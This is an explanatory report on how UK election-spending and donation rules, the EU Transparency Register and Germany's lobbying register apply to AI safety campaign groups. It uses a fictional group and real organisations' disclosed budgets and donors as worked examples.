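Separate rules govern who may fund a registered campaigner. A donation is money, goods or services worth more than £500 given towards regulated activity. Campaigners may accept donations only from a permissible donor, meaning a UK voter or a UK-based organisation other than a political party. A British engineer living in San Francisco can therefore donate if they are on the electoral register, but an American colleague in London who has no UK vote cannot.

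The campaigner must check each donor promptly and return any impermissible donation within 30 days. If someone passes on money for another person, the campaigner must find out who the true donor is.

The donation rules have two large gaps. They apply only to registered campaigners, so a British group that spends £9,000 on advertisements for certain candidates doesn't have to check who paid for them. They also don't cover money given for an organisation's general purposes. Backstop, the invented group that wants a ban on superintelligence, could not accept an American grant towards its election advertisements. But if an American foundation had given it £300,000 to spend as it chose, the grant would not count as a donation under these rules, even if some of it later paid for the advertisements.

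Backstop would need to be careful with that second route. If the foundation knew about the election plans when it made the grant, or if Backstop's application described them, the Electoral Commission could reasonably conclude that the money was for regulated activity.

### When groups campaign together

AI safety groups often work in coalitions, which can make small groups subject to the rules. Joint campaigning occurs when two or more groups agree on a plan with a common electoral purpose, each intends to contribute regulated spending to it, and at least one does. All the spending under the plan then counts towards each group's total.

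Suppose Backstop and two other groups agree to spend £5,000 each on advertisements for candidates who support AI rules. None would have to register for spending £5,000 alone, but the law treats each as having spent the full £15,000. One group can volunteer as the "lead campaigner", which registers and reports the whole campaign's spending. The other two then don't have to register, provided their separate regulated spending stays low.

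Signing a joint letter, lending a logo, speaking at another group's event and talking about common interests are unlikely to count as joint campaigning if the group makes no financial commitment. Giving money to another campaigner doesn't count as joint campaigning either, though the donation rules may apply.

### A list of candidates who support AI rules

Four weeks before a general election, Backstop asks candidates in England whether they would vote for binding rules on advanced AI. It publishes the names of those who say yes under the heading "These candidates will protect you from dangerous AI", and it pays to promote the list online. The heading doesn't mention voting, but the timing and the praise fairly clearly imply that readers should vote for these candidates, so the spending probably meets the purpose test.

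Backstop thinks it is spending £9,000, which would be below the registration threshold. It has forgotten VAT.

| Item | Amount that counts |
|---|---|
| Staff time on the survey and web page | £2,000 |
| Web design, £1,000 plus VAT | £1,200 |
| Online advertisements, £6,000 plus VAT | £7,200 |
| Total | £10,400 |

Backstop therefore has to register before its spending passes £10,000. Changes to the cost, audience, timing or wording would give different results.

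| Change to the plan | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Advertisements cut to £5,000 plus VAT, for a total of £9,200 | The spending is regulated, but Backstop need not register |
| Advertisements raised to £20,000 plus VAT, for a total of £27,200 | Backstop must register and report its spending and donations |
| List emailed only to subscribers | Not regulated |
| List published 18 months before polling day and removed a month later | Not regulated |
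| Every candidate's answer published in full, with no praise or criticism | Uncertain |
| Advertisements that praise one candidate in one constituency | Separate and stricter local rules |

It is uncertain whether the neutral version would be regulated, because readers may know what Backstop wants. Backstop could argue that it is only telling voters where candidates stand and leaving the choice to them. The Electoral Commission could reply that a group with a well-known position had no obvious reason to advertise the answers just before a vote except to influence voters. Backstop would have a stronger case if it included refusals to answer and candidates' reasons, gave no scores and had also published politicians' views between elections. Asking readers to question their candidates about AI would also be safer than asking them to choose one who supports AI rules.

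Publishing the list early may not keep it outside the rules. If Backstop left the page online, its cost could start to count as regulated spending during the regulated period, especially if Backstop updated the page for the election or advertised it again.

The Representation of the People Act 1983 regulates local campaigns. The law firm Mishcon de Reya distinguishes these campaigns, which are for or against named candidates, from general ones, which concern parties or broad categories of candidate. During the formal election campaign, a non-party campaigner may spend only £700 for or against a candidate in a constituency. An AI group that spent £5,000 on local advertising to reward one helpful MP would break this limit, even if its national spending was far below £10,000.

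### What a charity must add or avoid

A charity could not publish Backstop's original list, because the heading plainly supports the candidates who said yes. Registering with the Electoral Commission would not change this, because registration makes the spending lawful only under election law.

Charities can still back a party's specific policies during an election. The Charity Commission's *Charities and the general election* gives the example of a mental health charity that favours more money for NHS mental health services. An AI safety charity could similarly support a party's proposal for independent testing of powerful models.

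The neutral list is harder to classify. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that a charity might have to register as a non-party campaigner if its material could be seen to show which candidates or parties support its policies. This can apply even if the charity has followed all of the Commission's guidance, so having to register does not prove that it has broken charity law.

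An AI safety charity that wants to publish candidates' views should put the same questions to all of them and print their answers fairly, without scores, slogans or any hint about how to vote. Its trustees should record how the project serves the charity's purposes, and the charity should keep a running total of the costs, including staff time. It should also stay out of any joint campaign that asks people to vote for supporters of AI rules, because a charity may not ask for this itself.

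Few charities incur regulated spending, because campaigning that complies with charity law usually doesn't meet the purpose test. A non-charity such as ControlAI is freer to name the candidates it prefers, so it has more reason to learn the spending rules.

### Do the rules silence charities?

Charities have complained about the rules since 2014. According to Voscur, a voluntary-sector support body, charities that feel the law restricts their right to campaign have long called for reform. The Directory of Social Change calls the retrospective period "nonsensical" because a group may have to account for work it did before the election was called. After the unscheduled 2017 election, non-party campaigners asked for more clarity about the regulated period, according to the Electoral Commission's *New guidance supports charities to campaign with confidence all year-round* (2019).

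The law firm Bates Wells argues in *General Election 2024 Charity Campaigning* (2023) that charities mostly need to understand the rules to see that they are free to carry on. Voscur partly agrees. It reports that many charities think the rules are stricter than they are, and partly blames unclear guidance from the Electoral Commission.

Most charities spend too little to need to register, as Voscur points out. In a survey for an official review of the 2015 election, 11 of the organisations that responded had registered, five of them charities. The *Third Party Campaigning Review Summary of evidence* adds that at least eight organisations had not known about the duty to register at earlier elections. Some groups may therefore have stayed off the register because they did not know about the duty, rather than out of caution.

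The Electoral Commission's *First round of general election spending published* shows that 38 Degrees spent the most, £206,700, among the non-party campaigners that reported spending £250,000 or less at the 2024 election. Cruelty Free International spent £108,945 and Greenpeace Limited £95,851. These well-known campaigns spent far less than the national maximum, so the maximum probably didn't restrain them.

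Spending returns do not record campaigns that never happened because trustees feared a complaint or could not afford legal advice. This caution probably prevents more public debate than the spending limits do, although nobody has measured the effect well. Small groups are likely to be affected most, since a large charity can ask a lawyer about each leaflet.

The argument for regulation is that without it, a rich donor could get round the limits on party spending by paying outside groups to campaign for a party, and voters would not know who was paying. This supports limits and disclosure for large campaigns, but it doesn't require a test as vague as the present one or a regulated period of a full year. The official *Third Party Campaigning Review*, which Lord Hodgson completed in 2016, recommended a regulated period of four months and a test based on what the campaigner actually intended,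 but Parliament has adopted neither.

Hodgson's intention test would help an AI group that only wanted to discuss the issue during an election. But it would be harder to enforce, because a group that wanted to influence votes could leave that aim out of its documents. The current test lets the Electoral Commission judge the advertisement itself.

### Year-round rules and a new Bill

Recent proposals would mostly tighten the rules. Their immediate cause was the bribery case of Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who went to prison in November 2025. The following month, the government asked Philip Rycroft, a former permanent secretary, to review foreign financial interference in British politics. Reed (2026), the minister responsible, published Rycroft's findings on 25 March 2026 as the *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*.

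Rycroft wanted controls on non-party campaigners to apply year round. At present a group with foreign money can try to shape voters' views for most of a parliament and stop when the regulated period begins. Year-round rules would close that gap. They would also end the problem of regulated periods that apply retrospectively, because campaigners would always know that the rules applied.

Deciding what counts as electoral campaigning three years before an election would be difficult. If the purpose test stayed the same, most AI safety campaigning would remain outside the rules, because campaigners ask for laws rather than votes. A broader test could cover ordinary issue campaigns, including ControlAI's advertisements and the petitions it promotes. American funding for such work would then become a legal problem all year round.

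The government has not committed to a particular scheme. A speaker in a House of Lords debate quoted the government's promise to "commit to consultation and further work" on non-party campaigners, and worried about how long this would take (Westminster Brief, *Foreign Interference in UK Politics*). In another exchange, a minister listed stronger controls on non-party campaigners among the government's planned reforms, but gave no details (Westminster Brief, *National Crime Agency*).

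Spending limits are under separate review. In September 2026 two cabinet ministers, Angela Rayner and Louise Haigh, wrote to the Electoral Commission about campaign spending, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities*. Unlock Democracy, which campaigns for electoral reform, welcomed the review but criticised the government for avoiding a cap on donations. The review could lower the maximum for non-party campaigners, but this would matter little to AI groups unless they spent hundreds of thousands of pounds on elections.

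The Representation of the People Bill is further advanced. The government introduced it on 12 February 2026, according to the House of Lords Library, and carried it over into the next parliamentary session. MPs finished their work on it in early September. In late November it was in committee in the Lords, where peers had yet to consider some amendments, including *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*. Kambo reported on 26 November that the Electoral Commission was calling for a stronger Bill, so the Bill's final form remains uncertain.

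The government's policy paper *Political finance* (2026) describes the main changes to the rules on donations. Anyone who receives a political donation above £11,180 would have to assess the risk that the money came from a foreign or illegal source. Individuals who give more than that would have to declare any benefit connected with the gift. Campaigners would forfeit the full value of illegal donations. Unincorporated associations would have to register and report gifts at lower thresholds than now.

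Companies would face the biggest change. To donate, a company would need enough revenue to cover its gift, a UK headquarters, and majority ownership or control by UK voters or by UK citizens who usually live in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so it would fail the ownership condition. A non-profit company limited by guarantee has no shareholders, so its eligibility would depend on who controlled it.

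These tests would make it harder to pass foreign money through a British company to a registered campaigner. The policy paper mentions no change to the rule that exempts gifts for a campaigner's general purposes, and such gifts are the simpler route for an American funder.

The Bill would also ban donations in cryptoassets, such as Bitcoin, at least to political parties. New clause 72, in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), would treat any such gift to a registered party as coming from an impermissible donor, so the party would have to refuse or return it. This part of the clause amends the rules on donations to parties, but a separate schedule of the 2000 Act covers donations to non-party campaigners. Extending the ban to them would require a further provision, and it is unclear whether the final Act will contain one.

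Without such a provision, a registered AI campaign could still accept Bitcoin from a British voter to fund its election advertisements. The campaign would have to value the gift and confirm who gave it, which can be difficult with cryptoassets. Paying in Bitcoin would not make an American donor permissible under the present rules.

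## The EU Transparency Register: who registers and what they must declare

ControlAI's staff can lobby British ministers without registering. If they did the same work in Brussels, many senior officials could not meet them until ControlAI joined the EU Transparency Register. Its entry would state the group's total budget and name its largest donors, neither of which British lobbying law makes public.

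The European Parliament and the European Commission opened the joint register in 2011. The Council of the EU became a full partner when the three institutions signed the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which still governs the register. The agreement binds only the institutions, so a group that lobbies the EU without registering breaks no law. However, the institutions refuse certain meetings, passes and roles to unregistered groups, a practice known as conditionality.

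### Which activities count

The agreement covers any activity meant to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions. Its examples include meetings, consultations, hearings, public campaigns, draft amendments, opinion polls, open letters and research. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, activities are covered wherever they take place and however a group communicates, so emails from London to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are covered just as meetings in Brussels are.

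| What happens | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| An AI group organises an open letter asking the Commission for stricter rules | Yes |
| It commissions a study to support an amendment to the AI Act | Yes |
| It follows a bill's progress for academic purposes | No |
| It sends test data that a Commission official has asked for | No |
| An engineer writes to an MEP alone | No |
| Forty engineers form a network and write together | Yes |
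| An MEP and a campaigner meet by chance and discuss AI | No |

Research is the hardest of these to classify because its classification depends on the researchers' aim. A paper on how AI models deceive their testers would usually fall outside the register if researchers wrote it for other scientists. The same work would be covered if a campaign commissioned it to win over MEPs. Many AI safety institutes do both kinds of research, and the agreement offers no test for separating them. An institute that is unsure can register, and the form should take only 20 to 30 minutes if it has its information ready.

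A group doesn't have to register to answer a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. AI safety groups may often use this exemption because they employ many technical specialists. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, asks Backstop, the invented campaign group, how often a safety test misses a dangerous ability. Backstop could send the figures without registering, but the exemption probably wouldn't cover a follow-up meeting that Backstop had requested or an extra page arguing for a ban.

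The exemption for individuals is also narrow, covering only people who act in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others. A network of volunteers therefore counts as an interest representative even if it has no legal form, and the director of an AI group could hardly claim the exemption when pressing the group's demands on an MEP.

Chance meetings are exempt too, unlike under the British rules for consultants.

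### What unregistered groups cannot do

When negotiators agreed on the principle of conditionality, Parliament announced in *Mandatory Transparency Register* that registration would become "de facto mandatory". How far this is true varies by institution, because each sets its own conditions. Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), officials from the three institutions, listed these conditions in their presentation *Transparency in European Public Affairs*.

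| Institution | Closed to unregistered groups | Still open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Meetings with commissioners, their private offices and all managers down to head of unit; most expert group seats for outside interests | Meetings with staff who are not managers; public consultations |
| Parliament | Long-term access passes; speaking at hearings or co-hosting events on its premises; taking part in intergroups; meetings with its administration's managers | Meetings with MEPs |
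| Council | Meetings with its secretary-general and directors-general; thematic briefings; speaking at public events | Meetings with other staff, who should first consider whether it is appropriate |

Intergroups are informal groups of MEPs who share an interest, much like Westminster's all-party groups. The Commission's expert groups advise it on policy. An organisation can apply to join an expert group before it registers, but it must register before the Commission appoints it. Experts appointed in a personal capacity don't have to register.

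The biggest recent change came on 1 January 2025, when two Commission decisions closed meetings with directors and heads of unit to unregistered groups, as the register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024) explains. Until then, an unregistered group could meet any Commission official below the rank of director-general. The change matters to an AI group because a head of unit often leads the team that drafts a law or the guidance on it, and is easier to reach than a commissioner. The European Parliament adopted a similar rule for the managers of its own administration in May 2025.

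The rules for MEPs are much looser. Parliament recommends that they meet only registered groups, but does not require it. They must publish their scheduled meetings with interest representatives if the meetings relate to Parliament's work. Backstop could therefore spend a year briefing MEPs without registering, as long as the MEPs agreed to meet. But its employee would not qualify for one of the 6,000 to 7,000 access passes that Parliament issues each year, and Backstop could not co-host an event in the building.

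The Council's conditions cover its permanent staff, but national ministers and diplomats do most of the negotiating there. Each member state decides whether its mission in Brussels will meet unregistered groups, so a campaign that wants to influence the Council may face conditions that vary by government.

### Filling in the form as an AI non-profit

An organisation with branches in several countries registers once, and its entry covers the activities and resources of all of them. Backstop's London office and its Brussels employee would share an entry. PauseAI's case is less clear because its national chapters are becoming separate legal entities. Under the guidelines, the national chapters of one organisation share an entry, but bodies that are only affiliated with each other can register separately and declare the link. PauseAI would have to decide which description fits, and the secretariat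 that runs the register could question its decision.

The group next chooses which kind of interest it represents: its own or its members' commercial interests, its clients' interests, or non-commercial interests. This determines what financial information it must disclose. What the organisation does matters more than its legal status, so a non-profit association that speaks for AI companies represents commercial interests. Backstop would choose the non-commercial option, even though it is not a charity.

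Backstop must then name the EU laws and policies it is trying to influence. It should name the AI Act or a particular proposal to amend it, because "artificial intelligence" would be too vague. It also lists related campaigns, open letters and publications, as well as the networks it belongs to. The system automatically adds some facts, including the group's published meetings with senior Commission officials and the names of its staff who hold Parliament passes.

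Registrants also state how many people work on influencing the EU and how much of their time they spend on it. The register converts this into full-time equivalents, where one person working full-time counts as 1. Suppose Backstop's Brussels employee spends 40 hours a week on EU work, a researcher in London spends 20 and the director spends 10. With a 40-hour working week, their combined 70 hours equal 1.75 full-time equivalents (70 ÷ 40). Unpaid volunteers and interns count too. If a volunteer gave four hours a week to the campaign, the total would rise to 1.85.

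There is no minimum amount of lobbying time, so a group with one person who spends a tenth of their time on EU lobbying should still register. Time spent purely on research or on lobbying national governments does not count.

### How large gifts can stay anonymous

A non-commercial registrant states its total budget for its last completed financial year and its main types of funding, such as donations, public money and membership fees. It names a contributor, and the amount given, only if that contributor gave more than both €10,000 and 10% of the total budget in that year.

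| Total budget | Contributions the group must name |
|---|---|
| €50,000 | Those above €10,000 |
| €100,000 | Those above €10,000 |
| €1 million | Those above €100,000 |
| €10 million | Those above €1 million |

Only groups with budgets below €100,000 benefit from the €10,000 floor. All other groups apply the 10% rule, so a donor can give a large group much more than a small one without appearing in the register. In the guidelines' example, an organisation must declare a €15,000 gift if its budget is €100,000 but not if its budget is €1 million.

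Backstop's American grant of £300,000 is worth roughly €350,000. If Backstop had a budget of €1 million, it would have to name the American donor. A campaign with a budget of €5 million would not have to name the donor of a grant that size, because its threshold would be €500,000. In an extreme case, ten donors could fund an organisation's entire €10 million budget by giving €1 million each, and it would not have to name any of them, because none would have given more than 10%.

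When a whole network has a single entry, it may not have to name the main funder of its Brussels office. Suppose the office spends €400,000 a year and gets half of it from one foundation. If the office registered alone, it would have to name the foundation. But if it belonged to an international organisation with a budget of €3 million, the threshold for naming a funder would be €300,000, and the foundation's €200,000 would fall below it.

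Registrants must add together gifts from the same contributor. The guidelines do not cover one person giving through two foundations, so a group could probably treat the foundations as separate contributors.

A percentage threshold identifies the donors an organisation depends on heavily, and it spares large charities from publishing hundreds of names. But it is a poor guide to how much money a donor is putting into EU politics. If registrants also had to name anyone who gave more than, say, €100,000, the largest gifts would be visible and small donors would keep their privacy.

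New groups can keep their funding private for longer than established ones. An organisation that has not completed a financial year declares no budget or funding sources, apart from any EU grants, and it can register as "newly formed" for up to 24 months. Many AI policy groups are young and laws can move quickly, so a campaign could start when the Commission proposes an AI law and finish lobbying on it before having to name any private donors.

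### What an AI company declares

A company discloses what it spends on EU lobbying rather than who funds it. It adds up its lobbyists' salaries, its spending on advertising, events and consultants, and a share of its office costs and trade association fees. In one of the guidelines' examples, a registrant with 25 employees spends €100,000 on its office, or €4,000 per employee. If the equivalent of five employees work on lobbying, the registrant counts €20,000. If a company's trade association devotes 60% of its work to lobbying, the company counts 60% of its membership fee.

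The company then declares the total as a range. A company that spent €820,000 would choose €800,000 to €899,999. The top range is €10 million or more, so readers of the register cannot tell whether a company in that range spent €10 million or €30 million.

| | AI company | AI non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of EU lobbying | Within a range | Not declared |
| Total budget | Not declared | Exact figure |
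| Source of money | EU grants only | Types of funding, EU grants and donors above both thresholds |
| Staff time on EU lobbying | Declared | Declared |

The financial figures are therefore not directly comparable. If Backstop reported a budget of €1 million and an AI company reported lobbying costs of €1 million, Backstop's figure would include its rent in London, its British campaigns and everything else it did, while the company's would cover only EU lobbying. Staff time is a fairer comparison because both report it on the same basis, though it leaves out money spent on advertisements and events.

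If Backstop hired a Brussels public affairs firm, both would have to be in the register. The firm would name Backstop as a client, give a range for what Backstop paid and list the laws it worked on. It could not replace a client's name with a phrase such as "confidential information".

### Updates, conduct and complaints

Registrants must update their entries every year. They should also report changes, such as a big rise in the number of lobbyists, within three months. If a group misses the annual update, the system suspends its entry automatically and removes it after a further 15 working days. A small AI group could lose access to officials because the person who handled its registration had left.

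Registrants agree to a code of conduct with 16 rules. They must identify themselves and whom they represent, and keep their entries accurate. They may not seek information or decisions through dishonesty or undue pressure, or encourage MEPs or officials to break the rules that apply to them. A registrant that hires former officials must respect the confidentiality duties those people still owe.

Anyone can complain that a registrant has broken the code. The complaint must come within a year of the alleged breach and include evidence that a breach is reasonably likely. The secretariat sends it to the registrant, which has 20 working days to reply. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate information and the registrant corrects it within that time, the secretariat closes the case and the registrant stays on the register. So if a rival complained that Backstop had left out its American donor,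 Backstop could keep its entry by adding the donor's name before the deadline.

The secretariat removes a registrant's entry if the registrant does not correct a breach or if a warning would be too mild. In serious cases, it can also ban the organisation from registering again for 20 working days to two years, and publish the decision. The organisation can ask the heads of the three institutions' administrations to review these additional measures, and can then go to the EU's Court of Justice or the European Ombudsman.

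The secretariat cannot impose fines, whereas the British registrar can fine a consultant up to £7,500. Removal from the EU register may still be the harsher penalty. A two-year ban would harm a company with dozens of meetings a year far more than a £7,500 fine would, but it might barely affect a group that mostly runs public campaigns.

### How reliable and complete is the register?

Registrants provide most of the information themselves and are responsible for its accuracy. The secretariat screens every new application and can ask for supporting documents, but the agreement gives it no power to demand records from donors. In 2024 the secretariat checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries, according to Navarro and colleagues. In 2025 it had made more than 6,000 checks of new applications by mid-November, but only just over 1,800 of existing entries. The Commission's stricter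 rule on meetings probably brought in many new applicants, which may have left less time for checking old entries.

Outside critics can find some errors by comparing register entries with published records of meetings, but those records are also flawed. The Good Lobby, which promotes fairer access to policymakers, found that MEPs often describe meetings with phrases such as "exchange of views" and often fail to link them to the right register entry. The record of a meeting with an AI company could therefore show little more than the date, without saying what the company asked for.

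Campaigners have long complained that conditionality has too many gaps. *EU institutions reach agreement on new interinstitutional transparency register*, in The Parliament Magazine, quotes Margarida Silva of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, as saying the reform mostly made "small tweaks". ALTER-EU, a coalition of transparency groups, welcomed the smaller ranges for lobbying budgets and the duty to disclose hired lobbyists, but was disappointed that registration had not become a legal duty. Parliament had similar regrets in 2021, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. It wanted the rules on meetings to cover heads of unit, and it wanted a binding law to replace the agreement.

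Since 2025 the Commission and Parliament have met the demand on heads of unit for their own staff, but the Council has not. The change addressed one of the complaints in LobbyControl's *Oral Questions for designated Commissioner Šefčovič for AFCO members*, which had called meetings below director-general level "a massive loophole". The German campaign group had also complained that economic consultancies heavily involved in lobbying were missing from the register. A firm that writes studies for companies and never asks for a meeting still loses little by staying out.

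A newer gap is in how the Commission consults before it proposes laws. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the Commission's plans for revising its consultation rules would not require registration for targeted consultations, to which it invites selected participants, or a balance of views. Their case study is a package that weakened rules on companies' environmental and human rights duties, after closed consultations in which large companies were over-represented. The same could happen with AI rules. The register would still apply to any senior official's meeting with a lobbyist, but the Commission would not have to invite safety groups to its targeted consultations.

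Replying to an audit by the European Court of Auditors, the European Commission (2024) defended the register as a whole, citing its size and "consistently high rates of registration", and described it as an example for regulators across the EU. High registration rates suggest that organisations value the access that registration brings, but they do not show whether entries are accurate or how many organisations lobby without registering.

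A binding law could require every lobbyist to register and impose fines, but the three institutions would have to agree on it, and the present agreement took long negotiations. That agreement called for a review by 2 July 2025. On 3 July, the EU Transparency Register published a document mapping how the institutions had carried out the agreement, but the review has not led to a new one. A separate proposal concerns lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU, and the Council agreed its position on it on 2 December (*Transparency of interest representation*, 2026).

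### The dispute over EU money for NGOs

The most heated recent argument about lobbying in Brussels is over EU grants to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), especially environmental ones. Politicians from the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that is the largest in Parliament, accused the Commission of paying NGOs through secret contracts to lobby Parliament. In 2025 the EPP and groups to its right set up a working group to investigate. The Socialists, Liberals, Greens and the Left boycotted it.

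The investigators examined 119 funding contracts and flagged 63 as risks to the EU's reputation (Caccioppoli, 2026, *Fondi Ue alle Ong, 41 milioni sotto esame*). The working group adopted its report by seven votes to five on 24 November 2026. According to Giufrè (2026, *Last week, the EPP did it again*), the group found no concrete proof that the Commission had paid NGOs to lobby on its behalf, or that anyone had broken EU law. Giufrè writes for The Good Lobby, which opposes the EPP's campaign, but Mulder (2026) gives much the same account in the consultancy newsletter *EU Friday*.

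The report still recommends that NGOs not use EU money for lobbying or advocacy. Giufrè says an NGO in proven breach would lose access to EU funding for at least five years. Mulder describes a harsher plan to ban all operating grants for civil society organisations. Unlike project grants, operating grants pay an organisation's general running costs, so a complete ban would also affect NGOs that never lobby.

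The title of the EPP's statement, *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers' expense*, sums up its objection. Dirk Gotink, an EPP politician who co-wrote the report, had said in February that the question was whether the funding was politically undesirable, rather than illegal. That question is fair, because if the Commission proposes a law and also funds groups that urge Parliament to pass it, MEPs may overestimate the law's independent support. But this is a better reason to publish the contracts in full than to cut off the money.

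The contracts have an unpublished part in which NGOs explain in detail how they plan to use a grant. Critics of the funding took these plans for instructions from the Commission. Katzemich (2026) replies in *Defunding*, a LobbyControl article, that the NGOs write the plans themselves and decide their content. The register would not settle this disagreement, because it shows the amount and source of EU grants towards an organisation's running costs but not the plans.

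Katzemich also argues that NGOs need public money to balance corporate lobbying. The largest companies and trade associations in the register declared €382 million in lobbying costs for the previous year, while climate and environmental NGOs receive about €15.6 million in EU operating grants. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the NGO figure leaves out private donations and includes grant money spent on work other than lobbying.

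The report does not change any rules, and neither a committee nor the full Parliament will vote on it. It is intended to influence negotiations on the next EU budget. AI safety groups that depend on private donors would lose little if the recommendations became law. A non-profit with an EU grant for research on AI testing would be affected more, because it would at least need to show that other money had paid for its lobbying, perhaps by keeping separate accounts and timesheets.

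## What AI safety groups disclose in the EU and national registers

A non-profit in the EU Transparency Register has to name only its largest donors, but if it has few donors, those it names can account for almost all its money. One example is The Future Society, an American non-profit that works on AI governance. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) preserves the group's entry as of 23 September 2024. LobbyFacts is a searchable copy of the register's data, run by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

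### Two American groups in the EU register

The Future Society first registered in September 2018. It gives the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. Four people spent part of their time on EU work, the equivalent of two full-time posts. They worked on the AI Act, on a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The group reported a 2023 budget of €1,990,992 and named five donors.

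| Donor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

The McGovern Foundation's gift was below the 10% threshold, so The Future Society named more donors than it had to. The five gifts come to 96% of the budget. The group also says that sponsors of its annual conference provide 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue, which would take the total above 100%. The budget figure may be for spending rather than income, or the sponsors' share may be for a typical year.

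The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages charitable funds for many donors, who advise it on where their money should go, so someone else may have chosen to give the €377,000. The Future of Life Institute lobbies on the AI Act itself and also provided almost a fifth of the recipient's budget. This matters to anyone counting the two groups as separate voices for stricter rules.

LobbyFacts also lists seven meetings with commissioners' private offices. Five, held between October 2023 and June 2024, were about the AI Act, and four of those were with the same official. The other two, on strategic foresight, are listed for the same day with the same person and are probably one meeting entered twice.

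The Future of Life Institute's own EU entry contains something the register doesn't ask of non-profits, a figure for lobbying costs. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026), the institute put its EU advocacy spending for 2024 at €446,619, including salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. Six people did the work, equal to 3.25 full-time posts, and none of them had a pass to the European Parliament. (Longterm Wiki's headline gives the sum in dollars, but the statement it checked is in euros.)

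It is unclear whether ControlAI or PauseAI is in the EU register. PauseAI Global lists no EU register number alongside the Dutch foundation's company, tax and bank account numbers, but a national chapter could have its own entry. PauseAI's German chapter has declared in Berlin that it contacts members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and takes part in EU consultations, both of which count as lobbying under the EU rules. It could do both without registering, although the Commission recommends that respondents to its public consultations give a registration number, according to the EU Transparency Register.

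Other organisations have done more without registering. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for journalists, cites MCC Brussels, which it describes as a far-right think tank. MCC Brussels was unregistered and did not disclose its funding, but it co-hosted events at the European Parliament, whose rules require co-hosts to be registered. Corporate Europe Observatory complained, and the register's secretariat opened an investigation.

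### Setting the companies' figures beside them

Apple declares about €7 million a year for EU lobbying, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* (2025). In 2021 it declared between €3.5 million and €3.75 million. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), citing an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also raised their budgets significantly.

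| Registrant | Declared amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | About €7 million | EU lobbying |
| Future of Life Institute | €446,619 | EU lobbying, declared voluntarily |
| The Future Society | €1,990,992 | Everything the organisation does |

Companies declare their lobbying costs while non-profits declare their total budgets, which is the only reason The Future Society appears to have more than a quarter of Apple's resources. Its two-person EU effort must have cost far less than €2 million. The Future of Life Institute's figure is more comparable with Apple's, which is about 16 times as large. That ratio overstates the difference in spending on AI lobbying, because Apple also lobbies on competition law, app stores and much else, while the institute's EU work is mostly about AI.

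Lobbying totals for the whole industry need similar care. MacRumors puts the digital industry's spending at €151 million in 2025, with €49 million of it from the ten largest spenders. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP, puts the tech sector's spending at €73 million in 2026 and describes this as a rise. Freund's figure comes from a study that included only companies and associations spending at least €1 million. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) counts only 173 such organisations across all industries and notes that the true total for corporate lobbying would be much higher.

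Judging by meetings, the companies also seem to have a large advantage in access. According to MLex, AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, and the biggest technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day. Amazon had the most meetings with Commission officials, and Meta had the most with MEPs. The Future Society's seven meetings are not directly comparable with these figures, because they include only the most senior part of the Commission and date from an earlier period.

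Some corporate persuasion is hard to assign to any register. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper proposing new taxes and stronger safety nets for the arrival of very capable AI (Rojas, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, AFP, 2026). A company that sends such a paper to governments everywhere has to judge how much of the cost belongs in its EU register entry.

### Germany's duty to register

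The EU encourages lobbyists to register by restricting access for those who don't, whereas Germany requires registration by law. Germany's Lobbying Register Act covers attempts to influence the federal government and the Bundestag, the elected chamber of the federal parliament. The Bundestag passed the act in March 2021 and it took effect on 1 January 2022, according to the presentation *Umfrage Lobbyregister 2023* (2023). In June 2023 the governing parties proposed tighter rules in the bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023), and the changes applied from March 2024.

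The Act has two levels of duty, as GdW (2024), a federation of housing companies, explains to its members. Everyone who lobbies must follow principles of integrity, but only some lobbyists have to register. A person or organisation must do so if at least one of these is true:

- it lobbies regularly
- it intends its lobbying to be long-term
- it lobbies for others as a business
- it has made more than 30 separate lobbying contacts in the past three months

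The German Act covers contact with MPs' staff and with ministry officials down to head of unit, and a letter or an email counts. Churches, trade unions, employers' associations and some other bodies are exempt, but non-profits and foreign organisations have no general exemption. A ControlAI employee in Washington who regularly emailed members of the Bundestag would therefore bring the organisation within the Act, but could email British MPs without any duty to register.

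Registrants name the people who lobby for them and any recent public posts those people held. They list the laws they want to change, their clients, and their main sources of money. They also publish important position papers they send to the government or the Bundestag, with the date and recipients. For the last financial year, they report lobbying costs, gifts and membership fees in steps of €10,000 and publish their annual accounts.

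In Germany's register, a group must name any donor whose gifts exceed both €10,000 and 10% of all the gifts the group received that year. The EU register applies its 10% test to the group's whole budget instead. For example, a research institute with a budget of €1 million, of which €200,000 comes from gifts and the rest from contracts, would have to name a donor of €50,000 in the German register but not in the EU one. The two tests give nearly the same result for groups funded entirely by gifts, which include many AI safety groups.

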